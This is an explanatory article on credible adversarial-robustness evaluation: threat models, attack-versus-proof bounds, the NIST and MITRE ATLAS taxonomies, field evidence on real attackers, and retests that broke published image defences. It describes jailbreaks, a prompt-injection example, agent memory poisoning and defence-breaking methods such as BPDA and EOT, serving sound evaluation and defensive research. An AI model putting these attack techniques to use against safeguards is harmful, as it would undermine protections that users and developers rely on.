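# Measuring adversarial robustness credibly: threat taxonomies, adaptive attacks and repeatable benchmarks

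## What a robustness measurement claims and what a certificate needs

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as required when someone tries to make it fail. Researchers mostly measure it by attacking the system and counting the failures, and occasionally by proving that a given kind of attack cannot succeed. They developed most of these methods for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. In the 2020s the same problem arose in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents.

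Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be wrong about it. Ordinary random testing is little help because attackers deliberately search for an input that makes the system fail. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

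An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. For example, an attacker might change the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small to notice, choosing the changes to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier may then label the photograph "dog".

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should refuse. For example, if a school's chatbot is allowed to give hints but not finished answers, a pupil who gets a finished answer by asking for it as a scene in a play has used a minor jailbreak.

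In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so that the model acts against its user's intent. The user is the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, the page contains a line telling the assistant to print "HACKED!", and the assistant prints that instead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence test that works this way.

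### What the attacker knows and can do

No system can withstand an attacker without limits, who could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand alterations up to a certain size, a larger alteration that fools it may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute that claim.

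People argue most about how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards an error. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues further distinguish black-box attackers who see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs from those who see only the final text.

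The standard assumption is that a defence must hold even when the attacker knows its design. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, carried over to AI from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy, except for the key, and must cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it.

Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A defense may use fresh random numbers for every input, provided the attacker knows their distribution. Adding a single secret random vector to every output is not acceptable, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

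A defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, but the reverse doesn't follow. A white-box result may still understate the robustness of a product whose parameters never leave the developer's servers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. However, designs leak, and a secret design is much harder to replace than a secret key.

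If we follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows the defence, the test should include adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted against that particular defence. An off-the-shelf attack has settings tuned on older defences, so it can fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to security.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

For a classifier, the usual measure is robust accuracy: the share of test inputs it gets right under every alteration the threat model allows. As a formula:

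$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\min_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the classifier. *D* measures how far an altered image *x′* is from the original, and *ε* is the largest distance the threat model allows. The expression inside the brackets is 1 if *f* classifies every allowed *x′* correctly, and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages this over images, so robust accuracy is an expected worst case, with the worst case taken separately for each image.

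*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, often defines *D* as the largest change to any single pixel. On one standard set of small colour pictures, it sets *ε* at 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

The order of the two operations matters when a tester runs several attacks. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 220 images and another on 180, with 100 images in common. The stronger attack alone causes 220 failures, but the classifier fails on 300 different images across the two attacks, and the measurement should count all 300.

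Robustness is hard to measure because the claim covers every allowed alteration of an image. Accuracy on unaltered images can be estimated by averaging over a few hundred samples, but there is no similar shortcut for finding the worst case over a continuous range of alterations. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard for the usual distances, even when the network has a single layer. In practice, nobody has the exact figure for a large classifier.

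The formula usually can't be applied to language models, because a chatbot's answer has no single correct label and there is no agreed distance between one prompt and another. Testers instead report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved. A judge, either a person or a program, gives each response a yes or a no. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the resulting percentage as an estimate of an exact quantity, called the estimand. To define the estimand, a tester has to specify which goals count, under what conditions the attacker works and what "achieved" means. Many testers publish rates without specifying all of this.

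### Attacks give a ceiling and proofs give a floor

An attack that fools a classifier on an image proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Attacks can therefore only lower the estimate of robust accuracy, and the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed alteration to an image changes the model's answer. If it succeeds, the image is robust to those alterations. If it fails, the image may be vulnerable, or the method may be too crude to find a proof. The share of images with a proof is therefore a lower bound on the share that are robust, whereas attacks give an upper bound.

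Suppose a laboratory tests a classifier on 1,000 unmodified images, and the classifier labels 800 correctly. An attack makes it misclassify 300 of those 800, and a verifier proves that another 350 are safe.

| Outcome | Images | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any alteration | 200 | No |
| Right, but the attack flips the answer | 300 | No |
| Right, and a proof covers the image | 350 | Yes |
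| Right, with neither a successful attack nor a proof | 150 | Unknown |

True robust accuracy on these 1,000 images lies between 35% and 50%. For the same classifier, a paper that used only the attack would report 50%, while one that used only the verifier would report 35%. The attack's success rate is also ambiguous, because papers differ on whether they divide by all the images, which gives 30%, or only by those the classifier got right before the attack, which gives 37.5%.

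The table can also be used to check for errors. If any image belongs to both the 300 and the 350, either the attack code or the proof has a bug.

The interval applies only to these 1,000 images. If they are a random sample of a larger population, each end has a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Testing more images reduces that error, but narrowing the 15-point gap between floor and ceiling requires a stronger attack or a stronger proof.

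In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) report a real interval of similar shape. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the ceiling was 48%, and one verifier alone could prove 22% of the images safe. The researchers then ran a less compute-intensive verifier first and passed only the remaining images to the more intensive one, which often failed to reach an answer when used alone. This raised the floor to 36% without any change to the network.

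With a smaller alteration, the effect was even larger. The attack fooled the same network on 10% of the images, so at most 90% could be safe. The faster verifier proved 42% safe, leaving 48% unsettled, while the slower one proved 88% safe, leaving 2%. The slower verifier needed about five and a half hours per image for a network with 500 hidden units. Computing time had already been the limit in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), where the unsettled images were those on which the solver ran out of time.

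Most benchmarks publish an upper bound on robust accuracy, found by attacking the model. Croce and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that upper bounds from good attacks are usually much closer to the true value than proven lower bounds are, especially if the developer didn't train the network for certification. That seems right for image classifiers, but only if the attacks are good. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a stronger attack yields a lower reported robust accuracy, and that the lower figure is the better measurement. Developers who want a high score therefore have an incentive to use weak attacks.

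Language models usually have no proven lower bound on robustness. NIST describes many existing protections as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, without proof. An ASR of 2% means that the attackers tested, with the budget they had, succeeded 2% of the time. A stronger attacker could succeed on any share of the goals, up to all of them.

### A test can repeat perfectly and still be wrong

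In measurement science, a test is repeatable if the same laboratory gets the same result when it runs the test again, and reproducible if a different laboratory gets that result by following the same method. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". This definition is so precise that any two laboratories scoring the same responses will get the same score, but the score has nothing to do with safety.

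A failed robustness measurement is usually repeatable but measures the wrong quantity. Suppose a laboratory collects 500 jailbreak prompts that worked on older models, and a developer builds a filter from similar prompts. The test gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% on different days and in different countries. That figure is correct for those 500 prompts, but it is close to worthless as an estimate of what a determined person could get out of the model, because nobody in the test tried to get past the filter. Running the test another hundred times would narrow the error bars but still wouldn't measure what such a person could do.

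*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, points out that a benchmark can give the same score each time it is run and still cover too little of what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 public benchmark questions by the capabilities the EU's AI Act is concerned with. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% was about models making things up and 31.2% was about reliable performance. None was about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These gaps are in capability testing, but a fixed set of attacks can have similar gaps, and repeating the test won't reveal them.

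### From a test result to a certificate

Verification researchers call a proof about a single input a certificate. In product regulation, a certificate is a document in which an organization vouches that a product meets a requirement, and issuing one takes much more than a test result.

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) tried to list what a robustness audit needs. They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. The survey measured opinion, and the list has not yet been tested in real audits. Still, four of the requirements are hard to do without: a stated scope, a threshold, an independent tester and a condition under which the verdict lapses.

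In the 1,000-image example, the scope would name the version of the classifier, the kind of image, the size of alteration and the attacker's access. The certifier would then compare the threshold with the interval of 35% to 50%. If the requirement is 30% robust accuracy, the classifier passes, because the 35% floor is above it even after allowing for sampling error. If the requirement is 55%, the classifier fails, because the 50% ceiling is below it. If the requirement is 40%, nobody knows whether the classifier meets it. An attack result alone can show that a system fails, but not that it passes. A certifier who grants a pass on attack results alone assumes that no attacker within the scope will do much better than the testers did.

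Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence find it easy to believe in it once the standard attacks fail, which is exactly when they should start trying to break it. Independent review therefore matters, and Owotogbe and colleagues ask for a reviewer who has no conflicts of interest and enough access to support the claim.

The verdict also needs an expiry condition. A correct proof about a given model and image stays correct, but a new attack can lower the ceiling at any time. If someone publishes an attack that flips 120 of the 150 unsettled images, the ceiling falls from 50% to 38%, and a certificate that guaranteed 40% is void even though the classifier hasn't changed. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want reassessment when attacks change, as well as when models or data do. The EU's AI Act encourages benchmarks for high-risk systems but, as *Lost in Vagueness*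 (2025) points out, does not specify what counts as an appropriate one.

A certificate also needs a test that another laboratory can repeat. The easy way to get one is to prepare a fixed set of attacks and apply it unchanged to every system, but repeating such a test can reproduce the same misleadingly low success rates, because strong attackers adapt to the system they face. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve language-model defences, they achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them, though the majority had originally reported rates near zero. These results are harder to repeat because they chose a different attack for each defence and drew partly on a competition with more than 500 human participants, which another laboratory could not rerun exactly. They also warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable from one defence to the next.

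## The NIST attack taxonomy and the attackers seen in practice

A threat model has to name the attacks it covers, and two laboratories can compare results only if they mean the same thing by those names. NIST's report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides a standard vocabulary that sorts attacks on AI systems into numbered types. The OECD's entry on *Adversarial Machine Learning*, updated in May 2026, still describes the March 2025 edition. NIST has since reported an error on one page of the index, so anyone who cites the numbers should check for corrections.

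### How NIST sorts attacks

The taxonomy divides AI systems into predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to an input, as an image classifier does, and generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other content, as a chatbot does. For each type, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The main stages are training and deployment. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data or the model itself. Evasion attacks, such as those that use adversarial examples, alter the inputs to a finished model.

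NIST recognises three attacker goals for predictive systems. An availability attack stops other users from getting timely service, an integrity attack makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts training data or details of the model. NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, for generative systems, because their developers try to block harmful requests and some users try to get past those restrictions.

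NIST also lists what an attacker of a predictive system may control: the training data, the training labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at deployment. An attacker who controls none of these may still be able to send queries. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box, and "gray-box" covers everything between, such as an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data.

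Two examples show how the taxonomy sorts attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. The other uses the web page from the previous section, where a hidden line makes an assistant print "HACKED!" instead of a summary.

| Step | Stickers on a road sign | Hidden line in a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive: it picks a label from a fixed list | Generative: it writes text |
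| Stage | Deployment: training is over | Deployment: training is over |
| Goal | Integrity: a wrong label | Integrity: a wrong output |
| Capability | Control of the input: the attacker changes what the camera sees | Control of a page the assistant reads, but not of the user's request |
| Knowledge | White-box, where NIST files this attack | Black-box: the attacker needs only to guess that an assistant will read the page |
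| NIST's entry | Evasion, NISTAML.022 | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 |

If the sticker designers could only query the classifier, NIST would instead classify their attack as black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). If the hidden line had told the assistant to forward the user's emails to a stranger, the attacker's goal would be to breach privacy, but the attack's NIST number would stay the same, because NIST lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. A tester who reports only that number therefore doesn't identify the attacker's goal.

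NIST calls attacks like the hidden line "indirect prompt injection" and uses "prompt injection" (NISTAML.018) more broadly. This broader entry is the only one under misuse, so a jailbreak belongs there.

### MITRE's catalogue of techniques

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, draws the entries in its ATLAS catalogue from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders break into ordinary computer networks. In both, tactics are the attacker's goals, and techniques are ways of reaching them.

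In September 2025 ATLAS contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). In that release, MITRE also labelled techniques by the evidence behind them. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

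These labels matter because not every case study in ATLAS describes a crime. Several cover evasions of commercial malware and email filters, including products from Cylance and Proofpoint. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers carried these out to show a weakness, and that no attacks in the wild resulted.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios, and for thin coverage of AI agents and of attacks that mix text with images or sound. MITRE has since worked on its coverage of agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 new case studies and a move to monthly releases. The reliance on documented attacks is harder to fix because it also makes the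 catalogue useful as evidence.

### What a taxonomy adds to a measurement

A taxonomy lets a laboratory state what it tested in terms that others can check. In the 1,000-image example, the laboratory tested white-box evasion at deployment. Readers can see from the NIST index that it did not test poisoning, so a pass would not be evidence of robustness against a supplier who tampered with the training data.

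Shared definitions also settle some disputes about whether two results are comparable. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues) collects examples of researchers using the existing terms loosely. Co and colleagues give their white-box attacker the training data. Shan and colleagues withhold it but still call their attacker "white-box", while Hui and colleagues call almost the same attacker "gray-box". NIST's definition of white-box includes the training data, so Shan's attacker is gray-box, and that result should not be compared with Co's as if both assumed the same attacker.

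Taxonomies don't specify the attacker's budget or a test procedure. A black-box attacker who sends 100 queries and one who sends a million both fall under NISTAML.025, although the second could reduce robust accuracy much further. NIST also does not prescribe which attack to run, how long to run it, or who judges the result.

NIST's index and ATLAS's maturity labels also don't show how likely an attack is, so a hospital can't use them to tell whether to expect one attempt a year or one a minute. NIST expressly declines to recommend how much risk is acceptable. Testers would have to assess risk separately, for example with a probabilistic threat model, which states how likely different attacks are, or with severity scores for the harm a successful attack could do.

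### Doubts about tiny alterations

Because of the likelihood gap, researchers have long argued about whether they study the right attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences had mostly considered "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. In the usual game, the attacker starts with a correctly classified picture and may make only a tiny change to it. Gilmer and colleagues asked why errors found this way should be a different security problem from the model's other errors, or from inputs that an attacker makes from scratch.

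Some real attacks on face recognition do not fit NIST's definition of an adversarial example. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many of them aimed at pandemic unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues report that people wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. In a later case, US prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified in a $2.5 million fraud. NIST classes all of these as evasion, but its definition of an adversarial example requires similarity to an original sample. A man in a wig is not a slightly altered version of any particular photograph, and a test that limits changes to 8/255 per pixel would exclude his attack.

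*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also argues that it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems or to models outside vision, and that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

### Three case studies from industry

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that real attackers use the methods studied in research, such as the gradients a white-box attacker calculates to find the most damaging small change. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then examined three systems that people had attacked, either for real or in competition.

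The phishing study used data from a security company whose detector looks for fake login pages. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that a commercial detector of this kind compares a page's appearance with the websites of known brands. The detector classifies a page as phishing if it strongly resembles a brand's site without being that site, and as benign if it bears little resemblance to any brand's site. Security staff inspect the pages in between.

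Apruzzese and colleagues report about 9,000 uncertain pages in July 2022, but Vassilev and colleagues, describing the same study, give 4,600 and say the researchers identified 100 of these as adversarial examples. Dividing 100 by either total would not give a rate of attack, because most of the uncertain pages looked unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers examined only a small subset of the rest.

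The pages in that subset used old tricks. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of the ATLAS record, lists 25 cases of a restyled company name, 23 of a blurred logo, 20 of cropping, 16 with no company name, and smaller numbers for stretching, masking and other changes. The counts add up to 147, so some pages presumably combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires a gradient. According to the record, other parts of the detection system caught these sites, so evading the visual model was not enough to evade the whole system.

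Facebook's spam detector, the subject of another case study, has four layers. The upper layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries, so few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system doesn't respond instantly, and a spammer may not know which layer stopped a message or that a machine-learning model was involved. The spammer therefore gets little of the feedback that black-box attackers rely on in the laboratory.

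CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes the remaining case, a contest in which participants had to alter phishing pages to get past a detector without changing how the pages displayed. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an optimisation algorithm. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries misses much of the effort involved, because an attack that uses few queries may still take a person a lot of time.

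Academic papers rarely counted that time. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, similarly said in a tweet reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues that optimising an adversarial example costs a criminal business little compared with building a tool that can produce many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common.

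The phishing study sampled only pages that the detector was unsure about. It would therefore have missed any phisher who used gradients well enough to make the detector confidently classify a page as benign. At the end of their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues addressed whether real attackers compute gradients and acknowledged, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

### The case for worst-case testing

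Even if no criminal has ever computed a gradient, a laboratory may have good reason to. The next attacker may be better than the last, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) accordingly asks defences to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A worst-case result does this without any forecast. Write *S(x)* for the set of altered versions of an image *x* that the threat model allows, and let *A* be any attacker who picks from that set:

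$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x))=y\}\right]\;\ge\;\text{robust accuracy}$$

The left side is the classifier's accuracy against *A*. This accuracy can't fall below the right side for any attacker, so the bound holds even if we don't know in advance who *A* will be.

Testers use gradients that real attackers may never see because a stronger search brings the measured upper bound closer to the true robust accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues similarly justify white-box tests as a way to measure a system against worst-case adversaries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same procedure by trying random changes and keeping the best, so the gradient would mostly save time. However, the study assumes this equivalence, and its own results show that the gradient is good at picking out the changes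 that matter.

The inequality is a better reply to Apruzzese and colleagues than to Gilmer and colleagues. A worst-case figure is merely cautious if real attackers search less cleverly than researchers do. But it gives no assurance if *S(x)* contains the wrong alterations, because a classifier could withstand every change of 8/255 and still accept the man in the wig.

Laboratories can act on both points by choosing the set from what attackers do and then searching it as thoroughly as they can. For the phishing detector, the set would include cropped, blurred and restyled logos. A page would belong in the set only if it still deceived a person, a condition much harder to specify than a limit on pixel changes. Draganovic and colleagues demonstrated a possible way to measure this. They showed real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector to 126 people who didn't know the study was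 about phishing. Some pages fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others. A test that counts both kinds as equal failures overstates the harm from the easily recognised ones.

Cost is a better argument against always requiring defences to withstand the worst case. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that developers won't pay for a defence against an attack they think unlikely, and that a defence which stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable because such attackers are more common. This seems right for a company deciding what to build. A certificate could also cover such a defence, provided it specifies the weaker attacker and is not used to claim that the product resists attackers in general.

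### Attacks recorded in 2025 and 2026

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies software that monitors networks for intruders, repeats the finding of Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. Attackers can't see inside such a system, and it isn't designed to answer outsiders' queries, so simple changes made without knowledge of the model are the more practical threat. This reasoning carries over poorly to models whose parameters anyone can download, because attackers have white-box access to them from the start.

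Black-box attacks look weaker in practice as well. Researchers have reported success rates above 95% against image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that such attacks do less well on real cloud services than the papers suggest, and attributes the gap to several common testing mistakes. These mistakes overstate the danger, whereas errors in papers on defences usually understate it.

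The newest entries in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue are mostly about language models and agents. The September 2025 release added techniques such as planting false material in an agent's memory and using an agent's own tools to steal data. Talluri (2026) notes in *AUTO-ART* that ATLAS now has case studies of attackers deploying malicious agents and of compromised MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data. Limits on pixel changes don't apply to these attacks, which work through the text an agent reads and the software around it. Testing the model alone would miss part of this attack surface.

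An intruder may also use AI as a tool to break into an ordinary network. These cases should be counted separately, because they are not evidence of how well AI systems withstand attack.

Nobody can yet calculate attack rates from these records. EC-Council, a security training organisation, counts 57 case studies in ATLAS, up from 33 in September 2025, but the increase could reflect more attacks, more reporting or MITRE's easier submission process. The catalogue also lacks a denominator for a rate, such as the number of systems exposed or attempts made. The nine sources that Talluri reviewed included no field studies that tracked adversarial incidents in production.

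For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field needs most. Better sharing of incident and threat information came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. Until companies share such data, a certifier can say which attackers a test covered but has no sound basis for saying how often those attackers will appear.

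## Published image defences that failed when retested

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later tests have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences for image classifiers to be ineffective. Usually the classifier was weak from the start, but the attack used in the original test failed to find the weakness. The best-known retests date from 2018 to 2020, but researchers still make the same testing mistakes.

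### How an attack follows the gradient

To attack a classifier, a tester first defines a loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The gradient of the loss has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The usual white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows this gradient and alters the whole image a little at a time:

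$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i,y))\big)$$

Here *x_i* is the image after *i* steps, *y* the correct label, *L* the loss and *α* the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, and Proj brings any pixel that exceeds the threat model's limit back within it.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attack can change it by at most 8, in steps of 2. If darkening the pixel raises the loss, the attack takes it to 98, 96, 94 and then 92, where it stays unless the gradient changes direction. The attack adjusts all the other pixels at the same time and recalculates the gradient after each step, often for hundreds of steps. A cruder attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step.

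Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides the gradient that attacks follow without removing the weakness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case. Rounding an undefended network's final scores very finely barely changes its answers and leaves it just as easy to fool. But the gradient of a rounded number is zero almost everywhere, so PGD makes no progress. A tester who trusted PGD would report that rounding had made the network robust.

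### Nine defences retested in 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner retested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, under each paper's original threat model.

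These four show how far the numbers fell. The rows are not comparable with each other, because the papers used different pictures and limits.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the picture or rebuilds it, for example from patches of clean pictures | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
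| Random resizing | Rescales the picture and pads its edges at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards ones that a generative model finds likelier | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not push either defence's accuracy below what its paper claimed. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy under attack on small colour images. Until the retest, that looked low beside thermometer encoding's 80%.

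Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone. Its developers had trained the network against a weak attack, so the network did not learn to resist stronger attacks.

Athalye and colleagues needed two main remedies. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), deals with a step that blocks the gradient, such as JPEG compression. Call that step *g* and the classifier behind it *f*. Many such steps only clean up the picture, so *g(x)* is close to *x*. The attacker runs the image through *g* and *f* as normal, but calculates the gradient as if *g* had done nothing:

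$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

If *g* changes the image too much for this to work, the attacker substitutes a smooth function of similar shape. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The attacker uses the approximation only to choose the next step. The tester still runs the finished image through the real defence, so a poor approximation can make the attack fail but cannot produce a false success.

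Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If a defence resizes every image at random, a gradient calculated for one size may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages over many random draws *t₁* to *tₙ*:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" tested random resizing against attacks that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to carry out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

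Both remedies still work on current systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that take images of online shop pages as input. Against an attacker who didn't know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker used BPDA against the compression and averaging against the noise, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the error bars are wide, but for each defence they do not overlap between the two attacks.

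### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

Almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but the developers had often reused someone else's attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues did better with existing techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers.

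One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest numbers in each layer of the neural network, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image alters which numbers are kept, so the network's output changes abruptly.

Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps where the paper had used at most 40. The loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss along a line leading away from an image. The loss was flat, jumped suddenly, then was flat again, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient at any point described only the flat stretch around it, not the loss beyond the next jump.

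They estimated the average slope over a wider area by sampling 20,000 random alterations of the image at each step of the attack, which smoothed out the staircase. After 100 steps, the network's accuracy was 0%, compared with the 13.1% that the developers had reported. A version with adversarial training fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone withstands alterations of this size on nearly half the images, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had removed almost all of its benefit.

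The attack evaluates the network about two million times per image, and the defence would have passed a test limited to a few thousand evaluations. Athalye and colleagues consider such limits meaningless, because making an attack ten times slower doesn't make a classifier more robust. They are right about worst-case claims, but not about certificates that are explicitly limited to a weaker attacker.

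Not all thirteen failures were due to masking. One defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the classifier's scores shifted suspiciously. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. They had used EOT to allow for the noise, but their attack made the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label, which the defence could detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image to bring its scores close to those of an ordinary image from another class. Detection fell to 0%, lower than the false alarm rate on unaltered images.

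Another defence contained so much randomness that it misread unaltered handwritten digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could beat it by submitting the same picture repeatedly. The measured robustness of a randomised system therefore depends on how many tries the attacker gets, which the threat model should specify.

### Warning signs of a faulty test

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues contains a checklist for catching such mistakes. Most of the checks compare two attacks, one of which can do everything the other can and more. If the stronger attack does worse, something is wrong with the test.

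| What a sound test should find | Why a violation is a warning |
|---|---|
| Many small steps do at least as well as one step | Repeated steps are the stronger method, so an attack that does worse with them has probably got stuck |
| A larger permitted alteration never lowers the attack's success | The larger limit still permits every alteration that the smaller one did |
| With no limit, accuracy falls to zero | The attacker could replace the picture with one from another class |
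| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | A white-box attacker can use every black-box method too, so a loss suggests that the gradient is misleading |
| Random search finds nothing that the gradient attack missed | Random search ignores everything the attacker knows about the model |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | If the success rate rises, the tester stopped the attack too early |

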